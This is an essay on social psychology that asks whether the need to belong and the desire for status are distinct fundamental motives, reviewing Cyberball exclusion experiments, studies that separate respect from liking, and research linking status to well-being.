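# The need to belong and the desire for status as separate human motives

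## What the two motives are and what it would take to separate them

The need to belong and the desire for status are two motives that psychologists use to explain why people care so much about what others think of them. The need to belong is a proposed basic drive to form and keep at least a few lasting, caring relationships. The desire for status is a wish for respect and admiration. Most psychologists would accept that people want both, but they disagree about whether the two are equally basic. Some think each is a motive in its own right, while others think people seek respect mainly because it makes others more likely to like them and stay.

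Liking and respect often go together, but a person can have one without the other. In a garage band, for example, the guitarist might play far better than anyone else. The others follow her lead on songs and arrangements, but none of them would think of phoning her on a day without practice. The bassist misses his cues and nobody asks his opinion about the set list, but the rest of the band would miss him badly if he moved to another city. Leary, Jongman-Sereno and Diebels (2014) compare two people much like these in *The pursuit of status*, a chapter in Cheng, Tracy and Anderson's *The Psychology of Social Status*. They speculate that someone in the guitarist's position everywhere in life would probably suffer more than someone in the bassist's.

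### Acceptance and status

Acceptance, or inclusion, means being liked, welcomed and kept in a relationship or group. It depends on relational value, the social psychologist Mark Leary's term for how much another person values having a relationship with you. According to Leary and Gabriel's *The relentless pursuit of acceptance and belonging* (2022), people feel accepted when their relational value is as high as they would like in a given setting, and rejected when it is lower. So a man can feel rejected by a friend who is fond of him if he had hoped to be her closest friend.

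The name "need to belong" is slightly misleading because it suggests membership in groups such as choirs and unions, while the motive also covers relationships with individuals, such as a neighbour or a best friend. Leary and Gabriel concede that the phrase, which Leary and Roy Baumeister had used in 1995, may not have been the most accurate.

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person because that person seems useful to their goals. Leary calls this apparent usefulness instrumental social value. Deference here means going along with someone's wishes without being threatened, and it can include excusing them from chores or giving them first claim to scarce things.

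Anderson and colleagues treat the process as an exchange. Someone with a speech to give seeks out a good public speaker, shows her respect, and hopes for advice in return. Skilled people therefore gain status only if others expect them to use their skill to help. Status depends on the impression a person makes, so someone who is confident but incompetent can have high status. It also varies with the setting, and the same woman may have high status at work and very little in her family.

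Some researchers leave usefulness out of the definition. In a chapter in a book edited by Cheng and colleagues, Steven Blader and Ya-Ru Chen define status as prestige, respect and esteem in the eyes of others. Observers may grant this esteem for competence, but also for race, age or gender. Both definitions make status depend on other people's regard, so nobody can simply take it.

Leary and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of value in several ways. Relational value depends on a person's emotional importance to someone and goes with liking, whereas instrumental social value depends on what the person contributes to shared goals and goes with respect. People valued instrumentally are also easier to replace. A better guitarist could take over the guitarist's part next week, but a better bassist would not replace the friend. Children are the clearest case of relational value without usefulness,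 because few relationships matter more to parents even though children often do nothing to advance their parents' goals and require a great deal from them.

Liking and respect still overlap in practice. A large gift to charity can raise both by making the donor look kind and rich. People also seem to prefer friends and partners whom others admire, even when the admired skill is of no use to them. This overlap gives sceptics a reason to doubt that the desire for status is a separate motive, because if respect tends to bring affection, a person who wanted only affection would have good reason to pursue respect.

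Robert Hogan, a personality psychologist, draws a similar contrast between "getting along" and "getting ahead". In *Socioanalytic Theory*, Hogan and Blickle (2017) argue that people everywhere live in groups, which suggests a need for acceptance, and that every group has a status hierarchy, which suggests a need for status. They also include a need for order and meaning. They expect the two social motives to conflict, because people resent others' success even as they congratulate them on it, and because winning acceptance requires conforming to others' expectations, which makes high achievement difficult.

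Hogan's pair does not exactly match Leary's, because "getting ahead" includes power and control of resources as well as respect. The argument from hierarchies is also weaker than the argument from group living. A group could rank its members simply because everyone wants to learn from the most able, even if the most able don't care about status.

### Power, dominance, income and rank

Power is one of several things that can be mistaken for status. It is the ability to influence others by controlling resources or being able to punish. *The Self-Reinforcing Nature of Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008) treats power and status as distinct bases of hierarchy, with power resting on control over valued resources and status on respect from others. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who got the job through nepotism. His staff do what he tells them, but they do not think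 well of him.

Leary and colleagues point out that a garage band member who owns the equipment gets respect for contributing it. The others also have to defer to that member about when to practise, because they cannot play without the equipment. An observer who saw only the deference could not tell how much of it was voluntary.

Dominance is influence gained through fear, threat or force, such as a bully's influence over a victim. Researchers often contrast it with prestige, another word for status as used here. Anderson and colleagues exclude dominance from their review, partly because few scholars, if any, believe people have a fundamental need to frighten others into compliance.

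Income is also distinct from status. Anderson and colleagues cite a university research group in which status depended on technical skill, not pay. Wealth can earn deference, but only from people who are less wealthy, so a rich person gains no status from it among equally rich neighbours.

Rank, the broadest of these terms, is a person's position above or below others in a group, by whatever measure is used. *Self- and Other-Orientation in High Rank* lists control over resources, socioeconomic position, and respect and admiration among the possible measures. A person with high rank may therefore have a lot of status or none.

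This causes trouble when researchers measure one thing and draw conclusions about another. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* warns that almost no human brain-imaging design separates freely given deference from rank in general, so findings about rank may not carry over to status. Anderson and colleagues face a similar problem. They accept a person's place in a company's formal hierarchy as a proxy for status but advise caution, because a senior post also brings power.

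### What makes a motive fundamental

Asking whether people have a basic desire for status requires a test of what counts as basic. Anderson and colleagues take four criteria for this from earlier theories of motivation.

1. Satisfying the motive, or failing to, has lasting effects on well-being and health. A passing good mood is not enough. People who go without should show enduring stress, poor adjustment or illness.
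2. The motive drives a wide range of goal-directed behaviour. It should guide what people notice, think about, feel and do, and it should do so in many kinds of social setting.
3. The motive is not derivative, meaning that it does not exist only because its object serves some more basic motive. People want the thing as an end in itself.
4. The motive is universal, appearing across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

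The desire for status can be universal even if some people want it much more than others do and seek it in different ways. A man in a small hunting society would do well to improve his hunting, while a designer would do better to become good at brainstorming.

The list draws heavily on Baumeister and Leary (1995), who set out nine criteria in *The Need to Belong* to test their own claim about belonging. Most of the nine fit under the later four. The second of the four, for example, covers their separate criteria for steering emotion, directing thought, producing goal-oriented action and affecting many behaviours. They also drew a useful distinction between wants and needs, in that only an unmet need leads to some kind of pathology. One of their criteria, that a fundamental motive should help explain patterns in history, economics and sociology, has no counterpart among the four.

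Because of this borrowing, the desire for status has to meet much the same standard as the need to belong, which makes the comparison fair. The standard is partly a convention, though. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that scholars do not fully agree on it, and *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment*, a review of the questionnaires that measure such needs, reports no consensus on what makes a need basic. Some theorists think basic needs are innate, while others think people learn them.

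Most of the dispute is about the third criterion, which is also the hardest to check. Baumeister and Leary admitted that showing a motive to be non-derivative "is not easy". They also suggested that the need for power might come from the need to belong, which is close to what sceptics now say about status. Anderson and colleagues propose testing whether status still predicts well-being, and whether the desire for it still predicts behaviour, after controlling for acceptance.

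Status could be good for people independently of acceptance without their wanting it for its own sake, so the well-being half of that test is limited evidence of a separate motive. Iodine, for example, affects people's health whatever else is going right in their lives, yet nobody craves it. The behavioural half is more relevant, because what people pursue is better evidence of what they want.

### Four questions in one word

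When psychologists ask whether the two motives are separable, they may be asking any of these questions:

- Can researchers measure the two apart?
- Do the two have different effects?
- Do people want each for its own sake?
- Could a mind have one without the other?

A yes to one question does not settle the next. Anderson and colleagues use the desire for ice cream as an example of a derivative want, a particular form that hunger takes. Measuring the two apart is easy enough: after a full dinner, a child can report that she is not hungry and that she would like some ice cream. The two also have different effects, since hunger will send her to almost any food and the wish for ice cream only to the freezer. Neither fact makes the desire for ice cream a basic motive. (The full stomach does suggest that hunger is not the whole explanation. A liking for sweet things may be doing some of the work,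 in which case the desire would derive from that as well.)

The status debate has the same gap between what researchers measure and what people want. Leary did more than most to distinguish the basis of status from the basis of acceptance, but Anderson and colleagues list his 2014 chapter among the works proposing that the desire for status is a by-product of the need to belong. The two views are consistent, because people may try to be useful in the hope of being loved even if usefulness and lovability are quite different qualities.

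It would be just as hasty to conclude that two motives are one because they are correlated. Blader and Chen, in Cheng and colleagues, recall a similar argument about fairness. Researchers first found that people care about fair outcomes, and later that they also care about fair procedures. The early explanation was that people want fair procedures because those lead to good outcomes. Further work persuaded the field that concern for procedures was distinct, even though the two kinds of fairness often go together. Research on status may not reach the same conclusion.

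A single episode cannot show whether people want something for its own sake. Even acceptance, which many theories count as a basic need, is sometimes only a means. Leary and Gabriel describe a businessperson who joins a trade association to find customers and does not care about the other members. This example does not show that people want acceptance only as a means to other things. Likewise, an employee who seeks respect in order to make friends does not show that people want status only for the sake of acceptance. A better test would be a situation in which people know that respect will bring them no affection, now or later. If they still sought respect, acceptance could not be the reason.

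The last question, about what a mind could have, is different because a derivative motive depends on its source, but not the other way around. A person who has never tasted ice cream can be hungry without wanting it. But if the desire for ice cream came entirely from hunger, it should fade in someone who could no longer feel hungry. By the same reasoning, if people want status only for the acceptance it brings, a mind could seek acceptance without seeking status, but it could not seek status if it had no interest in acceptance.

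Even if people want acceptance and status each for its own sake, it does not follow that a mind could have one desire without the other. Both desires might depend on a single mechanism, so that removing one would damage the other. Similarly, someone may enjoy vanilla and strawberry each for itself, but a heavy cold will spoil both because both flavours depend on smell.

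## The need to belong and what exclusion experiments show

In their belongingness hypothesis, Baumeister and Leary proposed that people need frequent contact with a few others, most of it pleasant or at least free of conflict, within a lasting bond of mutual care. Either the contact or the bond alone should satisfy them only partly. For example, a sailor who spends months at sea has a bond with his wife but no contact with her, while a barman who chats with a hundred customers a night may have no bond with any of them.

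This is a narrower claim than saying that people are sociable, because it implies that not just any company will meet the need. Baumeister and Leary expected strangers to appeal mainly as possible friends, and time with disliked people not to help at all. They were less sure that the care has to be mutual, and thought it might be enough to believe that someone else cares about you and will go on caring.

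They also named findings that would count against the hypothesis, such as many people living happy, healthy lives in isolation, or many people showing no reaction when their relationships were about to change.

### The evidence for a need

People form bonds easily. In the Robbers Cave study, Sherif and colleagues randomly divided boys who had never met into two groups, and the boys quickly became loyal to their own side. The groups became bitter rivals, but when the researchers merged them and gave them shared goals, the boys adapted. Locksley, Ortiz and Hepburn found that people favoured members of their own group even when a lottery had put them there. This result bears on whether the need to belong derives from other motives, because a lottery gives nobody a practical reason to prefer one group to another.

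Bonds also form in bad conditions, where pleasant associations can't explain them. Elder and Clipp studied Second World War veterans forty years after the war ended and found the closest ties among those who had gone through heavy combat together and lost comrades.

People are also reluctant to let bonds end. Members of training groups due to disband promise each other reunions, most of which never happen. Kunz and Woolcott found that most people who receive a Christmas card from a stranger will send one back. Baumeister and Leary saw this as unwillingness to risk damaging a relationship, even with someone unknown, though politeness would explain it about as well.

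People without close ties have more mental and physical illness, as one would expect if belonging is a need and not just a want. But much of the evidence is correlational, and ill or difficult people may find it harder to make friends. Friends also give practical help, such as lifts to the hospital and loans, so perhaps people benefit only from the help and not from the bond itself. Rook compared practical help with companionship and found that both were good for people. Companionship seemed to matter more for well-being, except when someone needed a great deal of help.

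There is less evidence for the two-part version of the hypothesis. Weiss found that women who had recently moved to the Boston area were often lonely despite strong marriages, because their husbands were at work all day and they had no local friends. Gerstel and Gross found that couples who lived apart for work valued their marriages but missed small talk. Telephone calls were better for settling practical matters than for enjoying each other's company.

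Baumeister and Leary argued that contact without a bond does not satisfy the need to belong. They relied partly on impressionistic studies of prostitutes, which they admitted lacked rigour. Many of the prostitutes preferred to cultivate regular clients, even though a quick succession of customers would have paid better. Baumeister and Leary had firmer support for the claim that contact must be mostly friendly, since a bad marriage may be worse for health and happiness than living alone.

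### Satiation and substitution

Baumeister and Leary expected the need to belong to resemble hunger, which subsides after a meal and can be satisfied by different foods. People with enough close relationships should become less interested in forming new ones (satiation), and one relationship should be able to make up, at least partly, for the loss of another (substitution). Without these patterns, the motive would look more like a general liking for people than a need for a certain minimum of relationships.

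Students' social lives fit the idea of satiation fairly well. A university offers thousands of possible friends, yet Wheeler and Nezlek found that the great majority of an average student's meaningful interactions were with the same six people. When Reis asked students about their social goals, they gave "having lots of friends" one of the lowest ratings and sharing intimately with a few close friends one of the highest. Milardo, Johnson and Huston found that people spend less time with others, including old friends, as a romance becomes serious.

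Gewirtz and Baer tested satiation more directly in 1958. Children usually do better at a task when an adult praises them for it. In this experiment, praise worked especially well on children who had just spent a short time alone, but had no effect on children who had just come from an interview in which an adult admired whatever they said about themselves. Later studies replicated the result and found that the children still responded as usual to nonsocial rewards.

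The best experimental evidence for satiation in Baumeister and Leary's review comes from an experiment in which children received admiration from an adult, but it fits the hypothesis awkwardly. The children had no lasting relationship with the adult, and admiration is closer to respect than to affection. The experiment may therefore show that people can temporarily have enough of being admired.

Much of the evidence for substitution comes from people who have lost someone. L. J. Beckman found that the happiness of childless widows depended on how much they saw of other people, while that of old women with children did not. Lowenthal and Haven found that older people who had one close confidant were no more likely to become depressed when they began to see less of everyone else, while those without a confidant were at high risk. Divorced people have higher rates of illness, accidents and suicide,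 and remarriage seems to remove most or all of the extra risk. In several women's prisons, researchers found inmates forming make-believe families, with some women acting as parents and others as children or grandparents.

One relationship cannot always replace another. The same imprisoned women tried hard to keep in touch with their real children. Coyne and DeLongis concluded that good friendships do not make up for a bad marriage. People can apparently replace a spouse with a new one in time, but not with a casual companion.

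Baumeister and Leary called their conclusions on satiation and substitution tentative and asked for more systematic work. People in love may neglect their friends because they have limited free time, not because they need friends less. Someone whose marriage is failing may look for new friends just to complain about it.

### One motive or at least five

Substitution also bears on how many motives there are. Leary and Gabriel, who by 2022 preferred the clumsier phrase "acceptance and belonging motivation" to "need to belong", also raised doubts about whether it is a single motive at all. Drawing on work by Kirkpatrick and Ellis, they list five kinds of social connection that people seek:

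- membership of a large collective such as a village or nation
- a place in a coalition that works towards a goal, such as a hunting party or a committee
- a mate
- family
- friends

Each kind of relationship or group has different requirements for acceptance. People become friends with those who offer reliable company and support, but a hunting party wants members who can hunt. Evolutionary psychologists argue that solving such different problems would have required different mental mechanisms, which would mean that people have at least five motives for seeking acceptance.

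Leary and Gabriel give several reasons for thinking that the five are at least connected. A cruel or dishonest person will have trouble forming any kind of relationship. Rejection feels much the same whoever does the rejecting. And one kind of relationship can partly replace another, as when soldiers far from home become a sort of family to each other. Even pets and celebrities can stand in for friends to some extent. Leary and Gabriel suggest that people may have a general motive for acceptance as well as several specific ones, but add that nobody has examined the question carefully.

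The list also makes belonging harder to separate from status. Coalitions admit people for what they can contribute, which Leary also treats as the basis of status. A new committee member who wants her colleagues to think her useful may be seeking both acceptance and respect. If belonging divides into five motives, the desire for a place in a coalition may have more in common with the desire for status than with love for one's family.

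### How Cyberball works

Researchers can't ethically take away people's friends and families, so they use small, harmless exclusions. The most popular method is a computer game called Cyberball, introduced in 2000. By 2015, at least 200 published papers had used it and more than 19,500 people had played it, according to *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, a review by Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues.

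In the game, experimenters tell participants that they will be tossing a virtual ball with two other people over the internet. The other people do not exist, and a program makes all their throws. Experimenters take some trouble to hide this. DeBono and Muraven (2014), in *Rejection perceptions*, photographed participants on arrival, supposedly for a website, and showed them pictures of their fellow players, "Trevor" and "Cassie". They also asked participants to imagine that the game was happening in real life.

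A typical game has 30 throws and lasts less than five minutes. In the inclusion condition, each player gets about a third of the throws. In the exclusion condition, the participant gets two throws early on and then none. DeBono and Muraven's excluded participants watched the other two players, Trevor and Cassie, pass the ball to each other 28 times. Nobody tells excluded participants why the others have stopped throwing to them.

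Afterwards the participants fill in a questionnaire about four needs that Kipling Williams, one of the game's inventors, believes exclusion threatens. These are belonging, self-esteem, control and meaningful existence, which is roughly the sense that it matters whether one is there. Some questions ask how people felt during the game and others how they feel now. Williams expects the feelings during the game to be a kind of reflex, much the same for everyone and in all circumstances. He expects people to start recovering as they think about what happened, some faster than others.

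None of the four scales measures whether participants felt respected. An ordinary Cyberball experiment could therefore miss an effect on perceived standing, or detect it only indirectly through the self-esteem questions.

### The size of the effect

Hartgerink and colleagues combined 120 Cyberball studies with a total of 11,869 participants. On the first measure taken after the game, excluded players scored an average of 1.36 standard deviations worse than included players. Very few manipulations in psychology have effects this large. If scores follow a bell curve, about nine in ten included players would score better than the average excluded player. On the last measure in each study, taken an average of about five minutes after the game, the gap was still 0.76 standard deviations.

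The gap was larger still, at 2.05 standard deviations, in 19 studies with the most typical design, which used three players and 30 throws and asked about needs straight afterwards. Effects on behaviour towards other people, such as aggression or giving to charity, were weaker than effects on how participants felt.

The results varied far more from study to study than chance would produce, even among the 19 typical studies. They gave only mixed support to Williams's idea of a reflex. Circumstances changed the size of the effect on the first measure, which would not happen with a pure reflex. The pattern was closer to Williams's prediction when Hartgerink and colleagues looked only at scores for the four needs, but few studies had measured those needs late. Most participants were young (the average age was about 20), and nearly all lived in the United States or other Western countries.

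More recent studies have found effects of similar size. In *Facial Temperature Responses to Ostracism in Women*, 95 women played both versions of the game, and their average need satisfaction was 5.34 after inclusion and 1.86 after exclusion. The effect size was 2.86, but it isn't comparable with the average effect sizes above because it measures differences within each person.

Other new studies report the four needs separately, and exclusion sometimes threatens another need more than belonging. In *Effects of social exclusion on following the gaze of others*, exclusion raised the threat to belonging from 5.33 to 8.89 and the threat to control from 5.37 to 9.76. The difference was about 1.9 standard deviations for control, 1.7 for belonging, 1.3 for meaningful existence and 0.8 for self-esteem.

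*Effects of experimental ostracism on cortisol, autonomic regulation, and affective states*, a study of self-injury in adolescents, used a ball-tossing game played with people in the same room. Excluded players scored 1.27 standard deviations lower than included players on meaningful existence and 1.12 lower on belonging, but the two groups did not differ in self-esteem. The self-esteem result is surprising under sociometer theory, which treats self-esteem as an internal gauge of acceptance, but most other studies do find a drop.

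These results make it hard to treat Cyberball as a test of belonging alone. Someone who never gets the ball can't do anything in the game, so naturally she feels a loss of control. *Rejection Elicits Emotional Reactions*, a meta-analysis of rejection experiments, points out that if exclusion from a game blocks several needs at once, while other forms of rejection block only belonging, people should react differently to the two, or at least more strongly to one.

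### Paid exclusion, despised players and extra throws

In 2006, Ilja van Beest and Williams tested whether excluded players feel bad simply because they are missing out on something. They used versions of the game in which catching the ball cost money, so players who never got it ended up with more money. The excluded players still felt worse than the included ones. Hartgerink and colleagues' data include estimates of how much circumstances changed the effect in van Beest's two experiments from that year. The estimates are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is smaller than their margin of error.

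In 2007, Gonsalkorale and Williams told some participants that the other players belonged to the Ku Klux Klan. Exclusion by this despised group hurt as much as exclusion by members of their own group. *Is Ostracism by a Despised Outgroup Really Hurtful?* repeated the experiment and added a more direct question about whether people felt hurt. It combined its results with the original ones and found that exclusion by the despised group did not hurt significantly less than exclusion by the participants' own group, though there were too few results to rule out a small difference.

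Researchers often cite such findings to show how powerful the need to belong is, but the belongingness hypothesis doesn't obviously predict them. Baumeister and Leary thought that people want lasting bonds of care and that contact with disliked people does not satisfy this want. No participant could have hoped that three minutes of virtual catch would lead to a lasting friendship with two Klansmen. If the need to belong explains the hurt, it must work through an alarm that goes off at any sign of exclusion, including signs that don't matter. This is quite plausible, since missing a real exclusion could once have been fatal and a false alarm does little harm. But the players may instead have felt insulted. Being ignored by people one looks down on can be galling, even if one has no wish to be their friend.

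Some experimenters give participants more than their fair share of throws in a ball-tossing game, which they call over-inclusion. In *Reduction of rejection‐related emotions by transcranial direct current stimulation*, people with borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves intense fear of abandonment, felt least threatened after over-inclusion, more threatened after a fair share, and most threatened after exclusion.

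Other studies compare over-inclusion only with exclusion, so they can't show what the extra throws add. In *Examining the Effects of Ostracism and Overinclusion*, 32 people without an eating disorder scored 12.9 for belonging after exclusion and 21.5 after over-inclusion. Thirty patients with eating disorders scored 12.9 and 19.7, so over-inclusion helped them less. *Impact of social exclusion on salivary progesterone and estradiol in women* also found that women with borderline personality disorder felt more threatened than other women even after over-inclusion.

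If the need to belong can be satisfied, a fair share of the throws in Cyberball should be about enough, and it is not obvious why more should help. People with borderline personality disorder may need more reassurance than others. Extra throws may also convey something besides acceptance. Children in a park might keep passing to somebody's little brother because they are fond of him, or to the best player because they want to win. A Cyberball participant who gets extra throws cannot tell whether the other players like her or think she plays well.

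### Claims about social pain

Brain scans of people playing Cyberball popularized the idea that exclusion is a form of pain. In 2003, Naomi Eisenberger, Matthew Lieberman and Williams scanned 13 people and found that exclusion increased activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region also active during physical pain. They suggested that the two kinds of pain share an alarm system.

Later work weakened this claim. The region also responds to surprise and conflict, so its activity during Cyberball may reflect players' surprise when they stop receiving the ball. Woo and colleagues reported in 2014 that rejection and physical pain produce different patterns of activity, even within the regions they share. In 2021, Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng combined the results of many Cyberball scans and found no reliable activity in the region. Even a clear pain signal would not show whether losing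 people's affection hurts more than losing their respect.

### Exclusion as a sign of low standing

When two people stop throwing the ball to a third, she may conclude that they don't like her. She may also feel disrespected, concluding that they think she is no good or doesn't count. DeBono and Muraven asked their 44 participants how liked and how respected they felt. On a seven-point scale, included players rated how much the others liked them at 4.00 on average, and excluded players at 2.36. For respect, the averages were 4.09 and 2.05. Exclusion lowered felt liking by 2.01 standard deviations and felt respect by 2.53.

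Cyberball changes how respected players feel at least as much as how liked they feel. Included players gave ratings near the middle of the scale, so a fair share of the ball did not make them feel especially liked or respected. People who felt disliked also tended to feel disrespected, with a correlation of 0.70. A drop in mood or self-esteem after the game could therefore come from lost acceptance, lost standing or both.

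DeBono and Muraven then tested whether feeling disliked or feeling disrespected made people aggressive. They asked each participant to prepare a food sample for Trevor or Cassie, who supposedly hated spicy food, and measured how much hot sauce the participant added. Excluded participants added 0.71 ounces on average, compared with 0.47 for included participants. Feeling disrespected statistically accounted for this difference, while feeling disliked did not. When the researchers analyzed both feelings together, however, disrespect fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

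Their next experiment separated the two messages. They told 131 students that they were managing a team making a poster, and gave them written comments on their ideas from a fictitious employee. The comments were either friendly or unfriendly toward the student as a person, and either admiring or contemptuous of the student's ability. The students then decided how many minutes, out of 40, the employee would have to spend on maths, which the employee supposedly hated.

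| Comments on the student | Average minutes of maths |
|---|---|
| Disliked and disrespected | 18.5 |
| Liked but disrespected | 16.4 |
| Disliked but respected | 14.7 |
| Liked and respected | 14.5 |

Disrespect made students significantly more punitive, but dislike made no clear difference. The effect was modest, but it was larger in a third experiment, in which 46 students each received only one kind of message. Students whose supposed partner called them stupid assigned an average of 23 minutes of maths, compared with 10 minutes for those called mean and cold. In a fourth experiment, with 41 students, the partner wrote "I just don't respect this person" or "I just don't like this person", and students assigned an average of 13.8 and 5 minutes respectively.

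This is good evidence that contempt and dislike provoke different behaviour, although the last two experiments had only about ten people in each group. It is less clear that the students felt the two differently. In the poster experiment, contemptuous comments made students feel about as disliked as disrespected. In the final experiment, students who read that their partner didn't respect them and students who read that their partner didn't like them gave nearly the same ratings for both feelings, yet the two groups assigned very different amounts of maths. Across the whole sample, students who felt more disrespected did assign more maths. Still, the ratings suggest that people tend to take an insult to their ability as a sign of dislike, and an expression of dislike as a sign of contempt.

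Aggression is also a poor guide to what people need. Someone may retaliate over an insult but mind losing a friend much more. In the third experiment, students who learned that their partner disliked them reported a less positive mood than those who learned that their partner thought them stupid, although the second group was far more punitive. The difference in mood did not reappear in the fourth experiment.

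A different design tests self-esteem. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018), in *Is Self-Regard a Sociometer or a Hierometer?*, point out that several earlier experiments on acceptance had mixed it with respect. In one by Koch and Shepperd, for example, the feedback meant to convey acceptance included the statement "I have tremendous respect for my friend". Leary and colleagues offered people a place as either a group's leader or an ordinary member, but leading a group also means belonging to it.

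To avoid this, Mahadevan and colleagues invented a 90-item test that supposedly predicted how much status and inclusion a person would have in life. They gave it to 104 psychology students, most of them women, and assigned the results at random. They told each student that she was near either the 90th or the 35th percentile for future status and, separately, near either the 90th or the 35th for future inclusion. A student might read that people would admire her talents but keep their distance, or that they would enjoy her company but think her rather foolish. The researchers chose the 35th percentile because students in a pilot study expected to be above average and would not have believed a result below the 30th.

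Students felt better about themselves when they expected high status or high inclusion, and each prediction had this effect regardless of the other. Only the prediction about status affected narcissism, a more grandiose kind of self-regard that involves a sense of entitlement. A second experiment with 259 people and different questionnaires gave similar results.

A loss of standing can therefore lower self-esteem while inclusion stays the same, so the fall in self-esteem after Cyberball may be partly due to lost standing. The forecast experiment doesn't show how much, because a forecast about one's whole life is very different from a short game with strangers. It also had no group without feedback, so the good forecasts may have raised self-esteem more than the bad ones lowered it.

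Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that standing matters in exclusion. Across the four studies in *Isn't it fun to get the respect that we're going to deserve?* (2003), narcissists reacted to social rejection with more anger and aggression than other people. This makes sense if they took the rejection as a slight, but it doesn't show how much slights matter to everyone else. Dolan (2013), in *The power of height*, reports an experiment by Christiane Schoel and colleagues in which 40 students played Cyberball from above or below the other players. The higher position softened some effects of exclusion. Height is a common symbol of rank, but Schoel's team expected it to help by making people feel aloof from the game, and 40 students are too few to settle the matter.

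Even if losing standing affected people, that would not prove that they want status for its own sake. DeBono and Muraven themselves suggest that respect is one way people satisfy the need to belong. If so, disrespect could hurt because people take it as a sign that they will be rejected.

A better test of why exclusion hurts in Cyberball would be a game in which the others exclude someone out of respect. Players would win points by keeping the ball, and the others would tell the participant that they had stopped throwing to her because she was too good. If her sense of belonging fell as far as it does in the ordinary game, lost respect could not be the reason. If she hardly minded, much of the usual effect probably comes from the message that she is not worth throwing to.

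## The case that people want status for its own sake

Anderson and colleagues' status hypothesis is that the desire for status is a fundamental motive. If they are right, contempt could hurt even someone who is sure everybody likes her.

Anderson and colleagues argue that the desire for status meets the four criteria for a fundamental motive: status has lasting effects on well-being, people pursue it in many ways, they do not want it merely because of some other motive, and the desire is universal. A fundamental motive must meet all four, so the hypothesis fails if any of these claims is false. They also assume that meeting all four is enough.

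From these premises they draw nine predictions, which they check against research in psychology, economics, anthropology and public health.

| Criterion | Prediction | Main kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 1. People with higher status are happier | Surveys, ratings by group members, a few experiments |
| Well-being | 2. They have higher self-esteem | Surveys, experiments with false feedback |
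| Well-being | 3. People with lower status have more mental and physical illness | Health surveys, stress hormones |
| Range of behaviour | 4. People watch status closely | Tests of how well people judge who ranks where |
| Range of behaviour | 5. They work to gain and keep it | Observation at work, experiments on generosity |
| Range of behaviour | 6. They prefer groups and jobs that give them more of it | Choices between imagined options, commitment to groups |
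| Range of behaviour | 7. They react strongly to threats to it | Stress hormones, aggression after insults |
| Not derivative | 8. The effects of status remain after controlling for belonging | Statistical controls, some experiments |
| Universality | 9. The desire operates across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities | Comparisons between countries and groups |

Anderson and colleagues expected these predictions to hold for two reasons. First, many social animals seek status, and high status probably helped people's ancestors survive and have children. Second, high status still brings attention, privileges, influence and easier access to scarce goods, so people have a reason to pursue it in almost any group.

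The second reason fits poorly with the hypothesis that people want status for its own sake, because someone who wants status for its privileges wants it only as a means. The evolutionary reason doesn't have this problem. People may have evolved a desire for status because it led to food and mates, but they can want it now without wanting it for the sake of food and mates, just as many people want sex without wanting children.

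### Status and happiness

In the largest study in the review, Tay and Diener (2011) analyzed data from more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. They measured respect by whether people said they felt treated with respect and felt proud of something. In every region, people who felt respected were happier. Independently of belonging, respect predicted positive and negative feelings better than any other need in the study, including mastery.

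The data came from the Gallup World Poll, whose interviewers ask people to think about the previous day and then ask, "Were you treated with respect?" This wording is from *Diego-Rosell et al. (2018)*, an entry in the World Database of Happiness.

This is a weak measure of status. A hotel's whole staff may treat a guest with respect without the guest having any status among them, and feeling proud of something is closer to a sense of achievement than to status. Diego-Rosell and colleagues even used the respect question as one of six that measured happiness. If it partly measures happiness, it will naturally predict happiness well.

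Ng and Diener later analyzed answers from 838,151 people in 158 countries. Respect predicted positive feelings better than autonomy or social support did, according to a brief report in the newspaper Dawn (2014). The sample is large, but the study used the same question about the previous day.

In *The Local Ladder Effect* (2011), Anderson, Kraus and colleagues studied 80 members of 12 student groups, such as sororities. They measured each student's status by combining how much the other members respected and admired the student, how much respect the student reported having, and how many leadership posts the student had held. Students with higher status were happier, with a standardized coefficient of 0.35, compared with 0.02 for family income.

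They also followed 116 business students from a month before graduation to nine months after, when most had moved from a group of classmates to a group of colleagues. Those who gained status in the move tended to become happier, and those who lost status tended to become less happy. This is better evidence of a lasting effect than a single survey, though the students rated their own status, and happy people may overestimate how much others admire them.

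To test cause and effect, the same researchers showed 228 people a drawing of a ladder. For about half of them, the ladder represented standing in their important groups. Some of these people compared themselves with people on the bottom rung, who had no respect or admiration, which was intended to make them feel high in status. They reported greater well-being than those who compared themselves with people on the top rung. For everyone else, the ladder represented wealth, education and job status, and the choice of rung made no difference to well-being. But the result for respect did not replicate. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories, found an effect of −0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 in the original, according to FORRT's *The Local-Ladder Effect*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

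Anderson and Hildreth (2024), in *Status and subjective well-being*, acknowledge the failure. They suggest that thinking about an admired person may have put people in a high-status frame of mind, the opposite of what they intended. They then tried a different method. Students came to the laboratory in groups of five, filled in personality questionnaires and rated each other's status based on made-up scores. The researchers then told each student that the others had given her a median rating of either 4 or 6 out of 7.

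Among 226 students, those with the higher rating reported greater well-being, and the rating accounted for about 10% of the variation. In a second, preregistered experiment with 405 students, some first wrote about their most important values, which did little to reduce the effect. Among the others, the rating accounted for about 6% of the variation. In both experiments, students also felt better when their teammates had low ratings.

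These experiments show that news about one's status can change how one feels for at least a few minutes, but the first criterion requires a lasting effect. The change also has other possible explanations. The researchers had said that the ratings would decide who led the group in a later exercise, so a student with a 6 could look forward to being in charge. In the second experiment, among students without the extra treatment, a low rating made little difference if the teammates had low ratings too. The unhappy students were those rated lower than everyone else, and they could easily have taken this as a kind of rejection.

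Most of the health studies in Anderson and colleagues' review ask people to mark where they stand in their community on a ten-rung ladder. Most people take "community" to mean their neighbours, friends, colleagues or religious group. People who choose lower rungs have more depression and anxiety and worse cardiovascular health. In one study of depression, the chosen rung explained 9.5% of the variation in symptoms beyond what age, gender and race explained.

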